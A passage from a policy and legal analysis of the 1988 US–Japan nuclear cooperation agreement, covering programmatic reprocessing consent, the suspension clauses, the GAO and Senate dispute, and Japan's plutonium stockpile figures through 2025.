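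By November 1988, the governments had added guidelines for transport by sea. These call for a dedicated ship that makes no scheduled stops, with armed guards who are separate from the crew. An armed vessel must escort the ship unless other measures effectively make up for not having one. The crew must disable the ship's cranes and hatch machinery so that nobody can easily remove the cargo at sea, and an operations centre tracks the ship throughout the voyage.

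The United States does not formally approve each voyage, but the guidelines require a transport plan, with both governments' cooperation and assistance in preparing it secured in advance. Japan would find it hard to complete that plan without American officials' help. This may give Washington more practical influence over plutonium shipments than over reprocessing inside Japan.

Shipments of less than 2 kilograms of plutonium need separate consent, probably to discourage Japan from dividing its plutonium into small, lightly guarded loads. Under the main agreement, the strictest category of physical protection starts at 2 kilograms.

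The United States keeps its rights over the material while it is in Europe. Under the agreed minutes, the spent fuel becomes subject to the US–Euratom agreement when it arrives, and any plutonium recovered from it must stay at an Annex 1 plant unless the governments agree otherwise. When the plutonium returns to Japan, it becomes subject to the US–Japan agreement again.

### How much plutonium the rules cover

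The proportional rule for reactors without American-supplied equipment comes from paragraph 4 of the agreed minutes to the main agreement. As a formula, it is:

covered plutonium = plutonium produced × (American-supplied nuclear material used ÷ all nuclear material used)

Suppose a reactor not supplied by the United States burns fuel that is 60 per cent American-supplied and produces 100 kilograms of plutonium. The agreement covers 60 kilograms of that plutonium (100 × 0.6), and the United States has no consent right over the other 40. If the same fuel had gone into an American-supplied reactor, the agreement would cover all 100 kilograms.

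The governments apply the same method when Japan reuses the plutonium. If covered material makes up 30 per cent of a later batch of fuel, and that batch produces 50 kilograms of new plutonium in another reactor without American equipment, then 15 kilograms of the new plutonium is covered.

Counting by quantity is crude for fuel that contains plutonium, because a kilogram of plutonium does far more to sustain the chain reaction than a kilogram of uranium-238. The two governments therefore agreed to begin talks on a formula that would reflect each material's contribution. They also agreed to exchange an updated inventory each year of everything under the agreement.

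The 60 kilograms in the first example is an accounting share. If the fuel maker blended American and other uranium, nobody could pick out the "American" plutonium in a fuel rod. If the United States suspended its consent, Japan would still be free to separate the other 40 kilograms, but a reprocessing plant has to dissolve the whole rod. Unless the governments agreed on a way to divide such fuel, a suspension would probably stop Japan from reprocessing any of it.

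### What still needs separate approval

Japan still has to ask before it does several things with American-origin material. The main ones are:

- enriching uranium to 20 per cent or more;
- sending spent fuel abroad if it still contains highly enriched uranium;
- using a foreign reprocessing plant outside Annex 1;
- exporting separated plutonium, except for test samples of up to 500 grams that will come back to Japan.

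The last restriction means Japan can import large amounts of plutonium under the consent but cannot export large amounts. For example, it could not sell its surplus American-origin plutonium to another country without American agreement.

Laboratories and other sites outside Annexes 1 and 2 can work with small quantities of nuclear material once Japan has designated them under an agreed procedure. In each calendar year, such a site may process up to 1 "effective kilogram" of plutonium and highly enriched uranium and, separately, up to 1 effective kilogram of spent fuel. It may store up to 5 effective kilograms and reprocess spent fuel containing up to 500 grams of plutonium.

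An effective kilogram is a safeguards unit that takes enrichment into account. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For highly enriched uranium, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the uranium-235 fraction.

The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2019) is an example of a separate approval. It concerned three used reactor fuels containing 28.276 kilograms of American-origin highly enriched uranium, including 26.342 kilograms of uranium-235. The uranium was therefore about 93 per cent enriched, which makes it about 24.5 effective kilograms (28.276 × 0.9316²).

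In 2011 the United States approved a plan for Japan to cut up the fuel, dilute the uranium to about 18 per cent and use it in Joyo. By 2019 the plan was to cut up the fuel, remove its metal cladding and return the uranium to the United States. The change required a new approval under section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act.

The department did not explain why the programmatic consent was insufficient. One likely reason is the quantity, which was more than 24 times the yearly processing limit for a site outside Annex 1. Another is that the standing approval for transfers excludes irradiated highly enriched uranium. The processing limit alone does not explain the 2011 approval, because Japan planned to dilute the uranium at what appears to be the MOX plant already in Annex 1, though the initial cutting may have taken place at a different site. American officials were still reviewing individual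 Japanese plans three decades after the programmatic consent took effect.

### Consultation

If the United States objects to something Japan is doing, its mildest option is to ask for talks. Under Article 14, each government must consult when the other raises a question about the agreement's meaning or application. The agreed minutes also provide for talks about inspections and physical protection. Either government can ask to discuss amending or replacing the Implementing Agreement.

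Japan can continue reprocessing during these talks. If the talks fail, the two governments may agree to send the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding, but neither can force the other into arbitration.

### Suspension

Article 3 of the Implementing Agreement allows either government to suspend its consent to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or in the threat to its own security. The increase must come from an "exceptional case", such as withdrawal from the NPT or a material breach of that treaty, the safeguards agreement with the IAEA, or either US–Japan agreement.

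The clause's list of examples is not exhaustive, but a government may suspend its consent only in "the most extreme circumstances" and must make the decision at the highest levels. It must first consult the other side about the facts and whether suspension is necessary. It must also consider the economic effects and try to avoid disrupting nuclear trade and the operation of fuel plants. GAO pointed out that in the United States only the executive branch would take part in the decision.

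The suspension must be as narrow and as short as possible. Under the agreed minutes, if the danger concerns only one plant or activity, the United States can suspend consent for that plant or activity alone. For example, a serious security failure at the MOX plant would not by itself justify stopping work at Tokai.

The United States also cannot suspend activities in Japan because of events elsewhere or another government's actions, unless these clearly make the Japanese activities much more dangerous. A theft of plutonium in Europe, for example, would not normally justify a suspension.

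Japan does not have to approve a suspension before it begins, but its role in ending one is less clear. The suspension may last only as long as necessary to deal with the problem "in a manner acceptable to the parties", so Japan can argue that it should have a say in the solution. The United States must constantly review the situation and restore its consent as soon as circumstances allow.

During a suspension, the governments could still approve individual activities, including reprocessing, so Japan would return to something like the pre-1988 system for the affected plants.

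### Would a large plutonium surplus be enough?

A growing stock of plutonium at listed plants would probably not, by itself, allow the United States to suspend the consent. The stock results from activities that the United States has already approved, and there is no limit on its quantity. The United States could argue that a very large surplus was an "exceptional case", since the list of examples is open, but it would have to explain why the surplus had become an extreme danger.

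The State and Energy Departments described the consent more cautiously to Congress, writing that it applied only where reprocessing and later use of the plutonium "meet and continue to meet the criteria set out in U.S. law". This wording suggests that the consent could lapse if conditions deteriorated, but Japan did not sign that analysis, and the Implementing Agreement does not provide for automatic lapse. The suspension clause is therefore the better guide to what the United States can do.

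Paragraph 5 of the agreed minutes to the main agreement makes it even harder to suspend the consent on policy grounds. The governments must avoid hampering, delaying or unduly interfering with nuclear activities in either country when they apply the controls on storage, transfers, reprocessing, enrichment, physical protection and safeguards. Neither may use the agreement to gain a commercial advantage, undermine the other's nuclear policy or obstruct peaceful nuclear energy.

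This was an important gain for Japan after the Tokai dispute, because Japan would have a strong objection if American officials again used an inspection clause against its whole plutonium programme. The two governments later protected the consents in the same way, saying that their joint nuclear energy action plan would not adversely affect "the programmatic consents for reprocessing".

### The exception for older fuel

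The United States could also lose some of its own controls by suspending the consent. Under Article 13, the new agreement applies to American material that Japan held under the 1968 agreement, so the programmatic consent covers that material too. But if the United States suspends the consent for this older material, the new agreement's rules apply to it during the suspension only to the extent that the old agreement's rules did.

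The old requirement for a joint determination would still apply to reprocessing in Japan, but the United States would apparently lose the storage rights that Japan accepted in 1987, because the 1968 agreement did not include them. Article 13 thus ties the stricter rules for older fuel to the consent. This deterrent must have been strongest in 1988, when all the American fuel already in Japan had arrived under earlier agreements, and has presumably weakened as newer fuel has replaced the old.

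The governments also agreed to list the older items that would come under the new rules. For items left off the list, Japan promised only not to use them for explosives or military purposes and not to send them abroad without American consent.

### Ending cooperation and demanding material back

Article 12 contains the most severe measures. The United States can use them if Japan:

- fails to comply with Articles 3 to 9 or Article 11;
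- ignores an arbitration decision;
- ends or materially violates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA;
- explodes a nuclear device, whatever the origin of the material.

In any of these cases the United States may stop further cooperation, terminate the agreement, and demand the return of the items it supplied and the plutonium produced with them. Japan has the same rights if the United States breaks the rules. But Japan can act over an American nuclear explosion only if the device used material or equipment covered by the agreement, so the United States could go on testing weapons made from its own military stocks.

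Article 12 applies when a party "does not comply", which is a lower threshold than the material breach or similarly exceptional circumstance needed to suspend consent. Withdrawal from the NPT is an explicit ground for suspension but does not appear in Article 12. It would probably trigger Article 12 anyway, since Japan's safeguards agreement with the IAEA was made in connection with the treaty.

Before it acts, the United States must consult Japan about corrective steps and carefully consider the economic effects, including whether the two countries need other arrangements. If it demands items back, it must pay their fair market value. The demand could in theory include tonnes of radioactive spent fuel or the pressure vessel of a working reactor, but Washington would be more likely to ask for separated plutonium and unused fuel, which it could actually move. Stopping new supplies would be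 simpler still. Since July 2018, either government has also been able to end the agreement on six months' notice without alleging a breach.

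## Was the consent lawful, and why did Congress let it stand?

Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded on 29 February 1988 that the advance consent did not comply with the Atomic Energy Act. The State and Energy Departments maintained that it did. The wording of the Act supports the departments on whether Japan had made the promises that section 123 requires, but supports GAO on whether anyone could apply the test in section 131 to plants that did not yet exist. The agreement took effect anyway, because Congress could stop it only by enacting a law, and the Senate voted against doing so.

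### Why the agreement needed no vote in its favour

Reagan sent the agreement to Congress on 9 November 1987. In his message (Reagan Library, 1987), he cited sections 123b and 123d of the Act and enclosed the Implementing Agreement with the main text. He did not claim an exemption from any of the nine conditions in section 123.

A president may exempt a nuclear cooperation agreement from a statutory condition if he finds that insisting on it would seriously harm American non-proliferation goals or endanger security. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, whereas an ordinary agreement takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it.

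A joint resolution goes to the president for signature. Reagan could have vetoed a resolution against the agreement, and Congress would then have needed two-thirds of each house to override him. If every senator voted, 34 could have saved the agreement by voting against the override.

The 1978 Act originally allowed Congress to overturn an agreement without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a veto of this kind in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*. Congress then rewrote several laws to require joint resolutions instead, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* records. In February 1984 the Senate voted 74 to 16 to restore congressional review of nuclear agreements, but the bill died in negotiations between the two houses, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1984 Scorecard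 Vote* (1984). Congress adopted the present rule in 1985.

The Act gives opponents some help in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service (2008) describes an expedited procedure under which a committee cannot hold the resolution indefinitely and debate lasts no more than ten hours. But senators cannot amend the resolution, so in 1988 they could not use this procedure to keep the agreement and remove the advance consent.

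### The committees object

On 17 December 1987, 15 members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, a majority, wrote to Reagan to challenge the agreement. Four days later, 23 members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also a majority, did the same. Both groups wanted Reagan either to renegotiate the agreement so that it complied with the Act, or to resubmit it with an exemption, which would have forced him to win a vote in each house.

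The members who objected had some support in the record. A 1985 House report stated that Congress "fully expects" a president to resubmit an agreement if either committee recommends an exemption during the consultation period. GAO accepted that this expectation did not bind the president. Reagan did not respond to the committees' concerns before the consultation period ended. *Plutonium Pact With Japan Guts Proliferation Policy*, a critic's article in the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that some of the objectors had written the statutes in question.

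On 20 January 1988 the Senate committee sent the full Senate a resolution declaring the consent inconsistent with section 123. The resolution expressed only the "sense of Congress" and could not have stopped the agreement. Science for Peace's *Nuclear Proliferation and Nuclear Terrorism* gives the committee's vote against the agreement as 15 to 3, which matches the number of senators who signed the letter.

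### How GAO reached its conclusion

On 29 January, Dante Fascell, who chaired the House committee, asked GAO for a legal opinion. GAO's lawyers first considered whether a 123 agreement could contain reprocessing approvals at all.

The lawyers suspected that Congress had not intended to allow advance approval. Before 1978, American officials had approved reprocessing one request at a time, and section 131 seemed to turn that practice into a formal procedure. The 1978 Act had also deleted a phrase that allowed partners to transfer material abroad "as specified in the agreement", and instead required them to promise not to transfer or reprocess material without American approval. But the lawyers found nothing in the Act that specified which document must contain an approval or required a separate review of every request, so they declined to call advance approval unlawful in itself.

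They did attach the condition that approvals in a 123 agreement must satisfy section 131 as well as section 123. Otherwise, an administration could avoid the timely-warning test by moving an approval from one document to another. The departments had largely conceded this. They acknowledged that the Implementing Agreement would have been a subsequent arrangement if Reagan had submitted it separately, and they had tried to show that it met the requirements for one.

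The lawyers then considered section 123. Japan had promised not to reprocess American-origin material or send it abroad without American agreement, but the same package gave that agreement for 30 years, including for plants not yet built. In GAO's view, this left the United States with no real prior approval. American officials could suspend the consent in an extreme case, but only after a problem had arisen, whereas Congress had wanted them to judge the risk beforehand. Congressional committees would no longer receive a report before each approval, and the public would no longer see a notice. Advance approvals for three Nordic countries had seemed more acceptable because the United States would still decide separately whether their plutonium could be returned to them.

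The last step concerned timely warning, the test of whether the United States would learn of a diversion early enough to respond. Over 30 years, Japan's technical abilities, its relations with Washington, and inspection methods could all change. GAO did not think anyone in 1988 could say with confidence that warning would be adequate throughout that period.

A smaller dispute concerned public notice. Section 131 requires a notice in the Federal Register, but the Energy Department did not plan to publish one because the agreement would appear in the Congressional Record and as a House document. The lawyers objected that those publications mainly serve Congress, while the Federal Register serves the public.

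### The administration's case

The administration had set out its arguments in the papers it sent to Congress in November, so GAO was able to answer them directly.

Because the Act does not list the information officials must use to judge timely warning, the departments concluded that they could consider political and economic signs as well as inspections and physical security. To build a bomb, Japan would have to reassign key personnel and acquire special equipment and production facilities that it could not get at home. The departments expected the United States to notice these changes, even if inspectors were slow to report missing plutonium.

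The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote the formal proliferation assessment. It saw no substantive difference between promising to approve reprocessing under certain conditions and approving it now for as long as Japan met those conditions. It also argued that Congress had lost nothing, because members had up to 90 days to review the whole agreement but would have had only 15 days to review a subsequent arrangement.

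GAO rejected both points. If the United States only promises to approve, each later request still goes through section 131, and Congress learns of it. But under the Implementing Agreement, the executive branch alone decides whether Japan is still meeting the conditions. The agency's comparison of the two review periods is also misleading, because a 90-day review that ended in 1988 would be of little use to a Congress worried about a particular plant in 2005.

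### Testing the arguments against the statute

The text of section 123 supports the administration. It requires "a guaranty by the cooperating party" not to reprocess material without "the prior approval of the United States", and Japan gave that guarantee. Approval granted in 1988 comes before reprocessing in 1998, and the Act does not limit the interval. The guarantee also constrains Japan more than GAO suggested. Japan must still seek approval for activities the consent leaves out, and would have to seek it for the rest if the consent were suspended.

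Section 131 is a bigger problem for the administration's case. One clause commits the United States to consider "all requests for prior approval" promptly, and to try to speed up its decision when an agreement already sets out the terms. This is good evidence that Congress expected requests even from partners whose terms were fixed in advance, but the clause does not forbid a broader approval.

The administration's legal case was weakest on the timely-warning test. The Secretaries of Energy and State have to apply the test to reprocessing "in a facility", and they could do so for a plant whose design and inspection arrangements they knew. But for some of the planned Japanese plants, nobody had yet worked out the inspections. This objection hardly applies to Tokai, which apparently fell under the exception for older plants.

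Still, the Act makes timely warning the "foremost consideration", not an absolute requirement, and leaves the decision to the Secretaries' judgment. The Senate report on the 1978 law listed other factors, including a partner's commitment to non-proliferation, its security ties with the United States and the stability of its government. Japan did well on all of these. The Secretaries could therefore give timely warning the most weight, still approve Japan's programme, and claim to have followed the wording of the Act.

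GAO thought political signs could count towards warning if they helped the United States learn of a planned diversion or affected the time available for a response. But they could not replace a technical estimate of how long Japan would need to make a bomb. This seems right, because good relations with Washington might make a diversion less likely but would not make the engineering take longer.

The departments' argument that Japan lacked the equipment was at least technical, and it was reasonable in 1987. But it was a poor basis for a judgment that had to hold until 2018, because Japan could have acquired the equipment by then.

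No court resolved these questions for Congress. A federal judge had already dismissed a lawsuit over the Nordic approvals as unsuitable for judicial decision.

### GAO's alternative, and the word "programmatic"

GAO agreed that a close ally with an advanced nuclear industry needed predictable terms. It recommended a "generic or programmatic approval process" based on the clause about faster decisions. Under this process, the 123 agreement would set the conditions for reprocessing, and American officials would then approve individual requests quickly under section 131.

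Under this system, if Japan had asked to send a batch of fuel to the new plant at Rokkasho, American officials would have checked the request against conditions agreed years earlier and made a new judgment about proliferation risk. The two committees would have learned of the request before the approval took effect. The Implementing Agreement requires none of these steps once Rokkasho is on the list.

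Today, "programmatic consent" means the arrangement that GAO rejected, which it usually called "blanket approval". The term was already ambiguous in 1988. The Senate committee's resolution used it for the one-time approval, as did a footnote in the GAO opinion. Readers of documents from that time therefore have to check whether "programmatic" refers to a single approval for the whole programme or to quick approvals under terms agreed in advance.

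### The regulator and the Pentagon

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opposed the agreement but considered it lawful. In a letter to Fascell five days before the GAO opinion, its chairman, Lando Zech (1988), wrote that the commission had no reason to question Japan's non-proliferation credentials and agreed with the administration that the agreement met "all statutory requirements". But he repeated the commission's objection to approving future plants in advance.

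The commission mainly objected that the safeguards concepts contained few measurable standards. They called for inspections that would meet the IAEA's goals without quantifying those goals. For a large reprocessing plant, the commission understood that the goal could exceed 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, or more than 12 significant quantities. One concept relied on near-real-time accounting, in which operators measure material frequently while the plant is running. Zech warned that Japan could adopt this method, as the concept required, and still be unable to detect diversion well enough.

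The negotiators had not consulted the commission when they drafted the agreement. If they had, the commission would have asked for numerical standards or, failing that, a right to approve each plant's safeguards separately. It also objected that Japan could in some circumstances demand plutonium from the United States, so a nuclear-weapon state would be supplying plutonium to a country without nuclear weapons.

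The Defense Department's opposition carried less weight because Caspar Weinberger, the secretary who had objected most strongly, left office in November 1987. In any case, neither the department nor the commission could veto the agreement. The Act required the administration to consult the commission, but only the Secretary of Energy had to concur with the Secretary of State's text.

### Milhollin's testimony

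Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, gave the House committee a fuller case against the agreement on 2 March. In *Testimony* (Milhollin, 1988), he said that the United States controlled more than 80 per cent of Japan's plutonium and that its share would not fall below 75 per cent before the next century, so Japan could not use plutonium on a large scale without American consent. He argued that the United States was giving up this influence for very little.

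Milhollin expected Japan to extract more than 80 tons of plutonium by 2000, although it would need only about 10 tons for fuel. Even with the best methods, accountants could measure plutonium passing through a plant only to within about 1 per cent. For 80 tons, that is 800 kilograms, or 100 significant quantities, though the errors would be spread over many years and several plants.

He also rejected the administration's claim about timely warning. Plutonium oxide could be made into a weapon in one to three weeks, he said, but the IAEA took months to evaluate and report a discrepancy. American intelligence might notice a diversion sooner, but only by luck. The administration relied on Japan's open government and its alliance with the United States, but he pointed out that the agreement did not require Japan to keep either.

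This last argument was sound, but Milhollin went too far when he said that the United States could act only after Japan had diverted plutonium. The suspension clause names withdrawal from the NPT as a possible ground, and Japan could withdraw without diverting anything.

He worried more about Japanese companies than about the Japanese government. Corrupt managers in West Germany had recently shipped plutonium in unauthorised drums, and a Toshiba subsidiary had illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could help make quieter submarines. He feared that, with so much plutonium unaccounted for, nobody could prove whether a company had stolen any.

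According to the testimony, the United States had granted every Japanese request to use plutonium, so supporters of the agreement could reasonably ask why it should keep a veto that no president had been willing to use. Milhollin could answer that American officials had used their power to change the terms of a shipment. In the early 1980s, he said, Japan planned to send 250 kilograms of plutonium through the Strait of Malacca, where pirates operated, on a freighter with one or two guards. The United States held up the shipment until Japanese, American and French warships could escort it.

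He recommended keeping the existing agreement until it expired in 2003. If Congress accepted the new one, he wanted Congress to require American standards of physical protection, set a limit on undetected losses at new plants, and make each new plant pass the section 131 test before it was added to the list. The last condition would have addressed GAO's strongest objection while leaving the consent for existing plants in place.

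### Why the Senate did not block the agreement

On 21 March 1988 the Senate rejected the resolution of disapproval, S.J.Res. 241, by 53 votes to 30, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 486*. Seventeen senators did not vote, but the resolution would have failed even if all of them had supported it. Because disapproval needed both houses, the Senate's vote was enough to let the agreement stand.

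The procedure favoured Reagan, but it cannot fully explain this result. Opponents fell well short of a simple majority, so he never needed his veto. Most senators evidently did not share the Foreign Relations Committee's view.

Japan's record was probably the main reason Congress let the agreement stand. The commission that opposed the agreement had praised Japan's credentials, and critics had to base their case on future plants, accounting errors and corrupt companies. The agreement also had respected defenders outside the administration. Gerard Smith, who had proposed long-term approvals under Carter, argued for it in the Washington Post in February.

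The ban on amendments may also have helped. A senator who wanted stricter terms could only vote to reject the whole agreement, including the new American rights over storage and physical security. Rejecting it would have been awkward after more than four years of negotiation with a close ally.

An exemption might not have changed the outcome in the Senate, where the 53 senators who opposed disapproval could have approved the agreement if they had also been willing to vote for it. The House is harder to judge, because a majority of its Foreign Affairs Committee had signed the letter of protest. Reagan did not claim an exemption, so the agreement did not need a vote of approval in either chamber.

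### Plutonium by air, then by sea

When Congress reviewed the agreement, the standing approval in it covered plutonium shipments from Europe only if they went by air. Japan's parliament ratified the agreement in May 1988. Japan then expected to fly home 25 tons of plutonium over 20 years, starting in the early 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The aircraft would avoid American airspace.

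The plutonium flights worried people who had paid little attention to reprocessing. In *Legislative Resolve No. 97* (1988), the Alaska Legislature addressed the possible use of the state's airports for plutonium shipments and called plutonium "extremely toxic". The shipping casks had failed the required crash tests, according to *Risking Nuclear Proliferation*, an opinion article the Los Angeles Times published after the agreement took effect on 17 July.

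The Reagan administration therefore decided to approve transport by sea. Ships avoided the crash-test problem but were easier to attack. The same article cited an internal Pentagon report that called them "accessible and vulnerable to attack", especially in narrow waters such as the Panama Canal.

The administration sent the change to Congress on 20 September as a subsequent arrangement, which reduced the review period from 90 days to 15. That day, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official recorded that House committee staff wanted the commission's experts at a classified briefing on the change (Bradburne, 1988, *Briefing on Japanese Subsequent Arrangement*). Several members of Congress urged the administration to reverse its decision. Howard Wolpe, a Michigan Democrat, said he could not imagine "a better prescription for a national security disaster", the Los Angeles Times reported on 12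 October (*The World*, 1988).

The arrangement took effect that month and gave Japan advance consent to ship plutonium by sea for 30 years, according to Kerr and Nikitin. The administration had defended the original agreement partly because it gave Congress more time than section 131 did, but the administration now used the shorter section 131 procedure for a change that many members thought dangerous.

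The sea approval also showed a weakness in GAO's proposed solution. The administration used section 131, as GAO preferred, but issued another blanket approval. Section 131 sets no maximum length for a subsequent arrangement, so using it did not guarantee that American officials would review each shipment.

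## Has the consent given Japan a standing ability to build nuclear weapons?

Japan could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly if its government decided to, but it had most of that ability before the consent took effect in 1988. The consent mainly affected how much plutonium Japan has. Japan owned roughly 10 tonnes of separated plutonium in 1993 and 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. Over that period, the reactors Japan had planned for this plutonium failed, closed or never opened, and American officials no longer had a routine occasion to object.

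### The reactors that never burned the plutonium

In 1988 Japan's planners expected fast breeder reactors to become the main users of plutonium. The prototype was Monju, one of the planned sites listed in the Implementing Agreement. It shut down in 1995 after a sodium coolant leak, within months of first generating electricity. It ran for only 250 days in more than 20 years, according to the National Security Archive. The government decided to scrap it in December 2016, and no commercial breeder followed. A smaller experimental reactor, Joyo, has been idle since 2007 because of damaged equipment. Its operator postponed the restart for a second time in April 2026, according to Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again*.

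The fallback was MOX fuel in ordinary reactors. In 1997 the power companies planned to have 16 to 18 reactors using it by 2010, and to load 8 to 10 tonnes of plutonium a year after that. By the end of 2010 they had loaded only 1.9 tonnes in total, in four reactors, largely because host towns and prefectures worried about safety. One of the four was Fukushima Daiichi 3, which melted down in March 2011. Over the next 14 months, all of Japan's other reactors shut down.

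Fifteen reactors had restarted by 2026, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), the government's advisory body on nuclear policy, counts four of them as MOX users. These four could load about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year but have loaded far less. They loaded 198 kilograms in 2021, 629 in 2022, 631 in 2023 and none in 2024, according to *State of Separated Plutonium* (2025) from CNIC, an anti-nuclear research group in Tokyo. The Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) shows none in 2025 either.

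Some of the fuel may never be used. Chubu Electric Power has unused MOX fuel containing 213 kilograms of plutonium for its Hamaoka 4 reactor. In September 2026, after a scandal over falsified earthquake data, the company withdrew its application to restart that reactor.

### The stock since 1993

Japan's holdings grew fastest in the decade after 1993, when British and French plants were separating plutonium from Japanese fuel. The total first passed 40 tonnes in 2003, according to *Japan Moves to Reduce Plutonium Reserves Amid International Concern*. It reached 43.1 tonnes at the end of 2004, up 2.4 tonnes from a year earlier. *Japan's plutonium stockpile tops 43 tons* (2005) linked the increase to the suspension of the MOX programme.

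The table gives later official figures in tonnes. Japan's Cabinet Office published the figures for 2015 and 2016 in *The Status Report of Plutonium Management in Japan* (2017), those for 2017 and 2018 in the 2019 report of the same title, and those for 2023 in its status report of August 2025. The 2021 figures come from CNIC, and the last two rows come from the 2026 report.

| End of year | Total | In Japan | In Britain | In France |
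|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 47.9 | 10.8 | 20.9 | 16.2 |
| 2016 | 46.9 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 16.2 |
| 2017 | 47.3 | 10.5 | 21.2 | 15.5 |
| 2018 | 45.7 | 9.0 | 21.2 | 15.5 |
| 2021 | 45.8 | 9.3 | 21.8 | 14.8 |
| 2023 | 44.5 | 8.6 | 21.7 | 14.1 |
| 2024 | 44.4 | 8.6 | 21.7 | 14.1 |
| 2025 | 44.4 | 9.9 | 21.7 | 12.8 |

Because of rounding, some rows do not add up exactly.

Japan's total plutonium stock fell in 2016 and 2018 because reactors were loaded with MOX fuel containing 0.9 tonnes of plutonium in the first year and 1.5 tonnes in the second. In 2016 Japan also shipped 325 kilograms of research plutonium abroad. The domestic stock rose in 2025 because 1.3 tonnes came back from France in 32 fuel assemblies for the Takahama power station. Each assembly holds about 40 kilograms of plutonium, or five of the IAEA's "significant quantities". The amount held in Britain has hardly changed, and Britain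 closed its MOX plant in 2011.

Nine countries take part in the IAEA's voluntary plutonium guidelines. At the end of 2024, the only ones besides Japan that reported a tonne or more on their own soil were Britain, France, Russia and the United States, all of which have nuclear weapons. (China did not report.)

### Why sources from around 2018 give different totals

Writers in 2017 and 2018 put Japan's plutonium stock at 45, 47 or 48 tonnes, largely because they used figures for different years. The government publishes its count about seven months after the end of the year it covers, so in June 2017 the latest figure was still the 47.9 tonnes for 2015. That is probably the source of the "48 tons" in the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's editorial that month, *Japan-U.S. Civil Nuclear Agreement*. The next two official totals, 46.9 and 47.3 tonnes, both round to 47.

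In 2018 some writers still put Japan's plutonium stockpile at 48 tonnes because the accounts, which showed 47.3 tonnes, did not yet include another 0.6 tonnes held in Britain. Including it brings the total to 47.9 tonnes. Britain had already credited Japan with an extra 393 kilograms in 2017. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2017* (2018) attributes that increase to continuing separation, but CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as of 31 Dec. 2017)* says that the British plant had finished reprocessing Japan's fuel and that Britain had recalculated the amounts.

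The 45-tonne figure was rough. Gilinsky and Sokolski (2018), in *Make US-Japanese nuclear cooperation stable again*, added roughly 10 tonnes of plutonium in Japan to 35 tonnes abroad, although the official figure for the plutonium abroad was then nearly 37 tonnes. The official total had dropped to 45.7 tonnes by the end of 2018.

Two smaller details in the 2016 data can mislead. A change in the IAEA's reporting definition that year added 251 kilograms of unused fuel already loaded in Monju. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2017 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to IAEA* (2018) also gives Japan's declared total for 2016 as 47.8 tonnes, but the figures in the declaration printed in the Cabinet Office's report add up to 46.9 tonnes. The higher number is so close to the 2015 total that it may belong to that year.

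### Rokkasho in late 2026

At full capacity, the Rokkasho plant would reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Each tonne yields about 10 kilograms of plutonium, so the plant would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, four times what the present MOX reactors could load.

Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, which is owned mostly by the power companies, started building the plant in 1993 and planned to open it in 1997. Technical problems delayed it for years, and after Fukushima it also had to meet stricter safety rules. The estimated construction cost rose from 760 billion yen in 1993 to 2.85 trillion yen by 2018. The company now plans to finish by March 2027, the end of Japan's 2026 fiscal year. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, the company expects to recover no plutonium before then, at most 0.6 tonnes the following fiscal year, and at most 1.4 tonnes the year after.

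The neighbouring MOX plant will not start making fuel until fiscal 2030, and the operators say newly separated plutonium will take about four years to reach a power station. The commission therefore forecasts that the national plutonium stock could rise from 43.6 tonnes in March 2028 to as much as 45.0 tonnes a year later, although Japan's declared policy since 2018 has been to reduce it.

Until Rokkasho opens, Japan has no working reprocessing plant, because the older one at Tokai is being dismantled. Rokkasho already holds about 3.6 tonnes of plutonium from test runs in the 2000s.

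An official Japanese analysis in 2011 estimated that reprocessing and MOX fuel would cost about nine times as much as ordinary uranium fuel, even after counting the cost of storing and burying the spent uranium fuel. The government's willingness to keep paying this much invites suspicion about its motives, but an ordinary explanation is that reactor pools are filling up and the spent fuel has to go somewhere. The prefecture and village that host Rokkasho accepted spent fuel on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it. Under a 1998 memorandum, the company must take steps such as removing the fuel if reprocessing becomes extremely difficult. The power companies would then have to find other communities willing to take it.

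### From tonnes to bombs

Estimates of how many weapons Japan's plutonium stock could make depend on the amount assumed for each one. Montgomery, in *U.S., Japan Extend Nuclear Agreement*, says more than 47 tonnes is enough for around 6,000 warheads, which implies about 8 kilograms each, the IAEA's significant quantity. Gilinsky and Sokolski say 45 tonnes is enough for nearly 9,000 bombs, which implies 5 kilograms each.

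| Plutonium | Weapons at 8 kg | Weapons at 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 47 tonnes (whole stock around 2017) | about 5,900 | 9,400 |
| 44.4 tonnes (whole stock, end of 2025) | 5,550 | about 8,900 |
| 9.9 tonnes (stock in Japan, end of 2025) | about 1,240 | about 1,980 |
| 8 tonnes (one full year at Rokkasho) | 1,000 | 1,600 |

The third row is the relevant one for a sudden decision to build weapons. Japan could not use the plutonium in Britain and France unless those governments shipped it. The Cabinet Office argues that this material raises little concern because it is due to return as finished MOX fuel. That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because fresh MOX fuel still contains plutonium usable in weapons.

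Even the third row gives little indication of how soon Japan could have a weapon. The first few bombs would need some tens of kilograms of plutonium, and Japan has had far more than that for decades. Another tonne would allow a larger arsenal but would hardly shorten the time needed to build the first weapon.

### Would power-reactor plutonium work?

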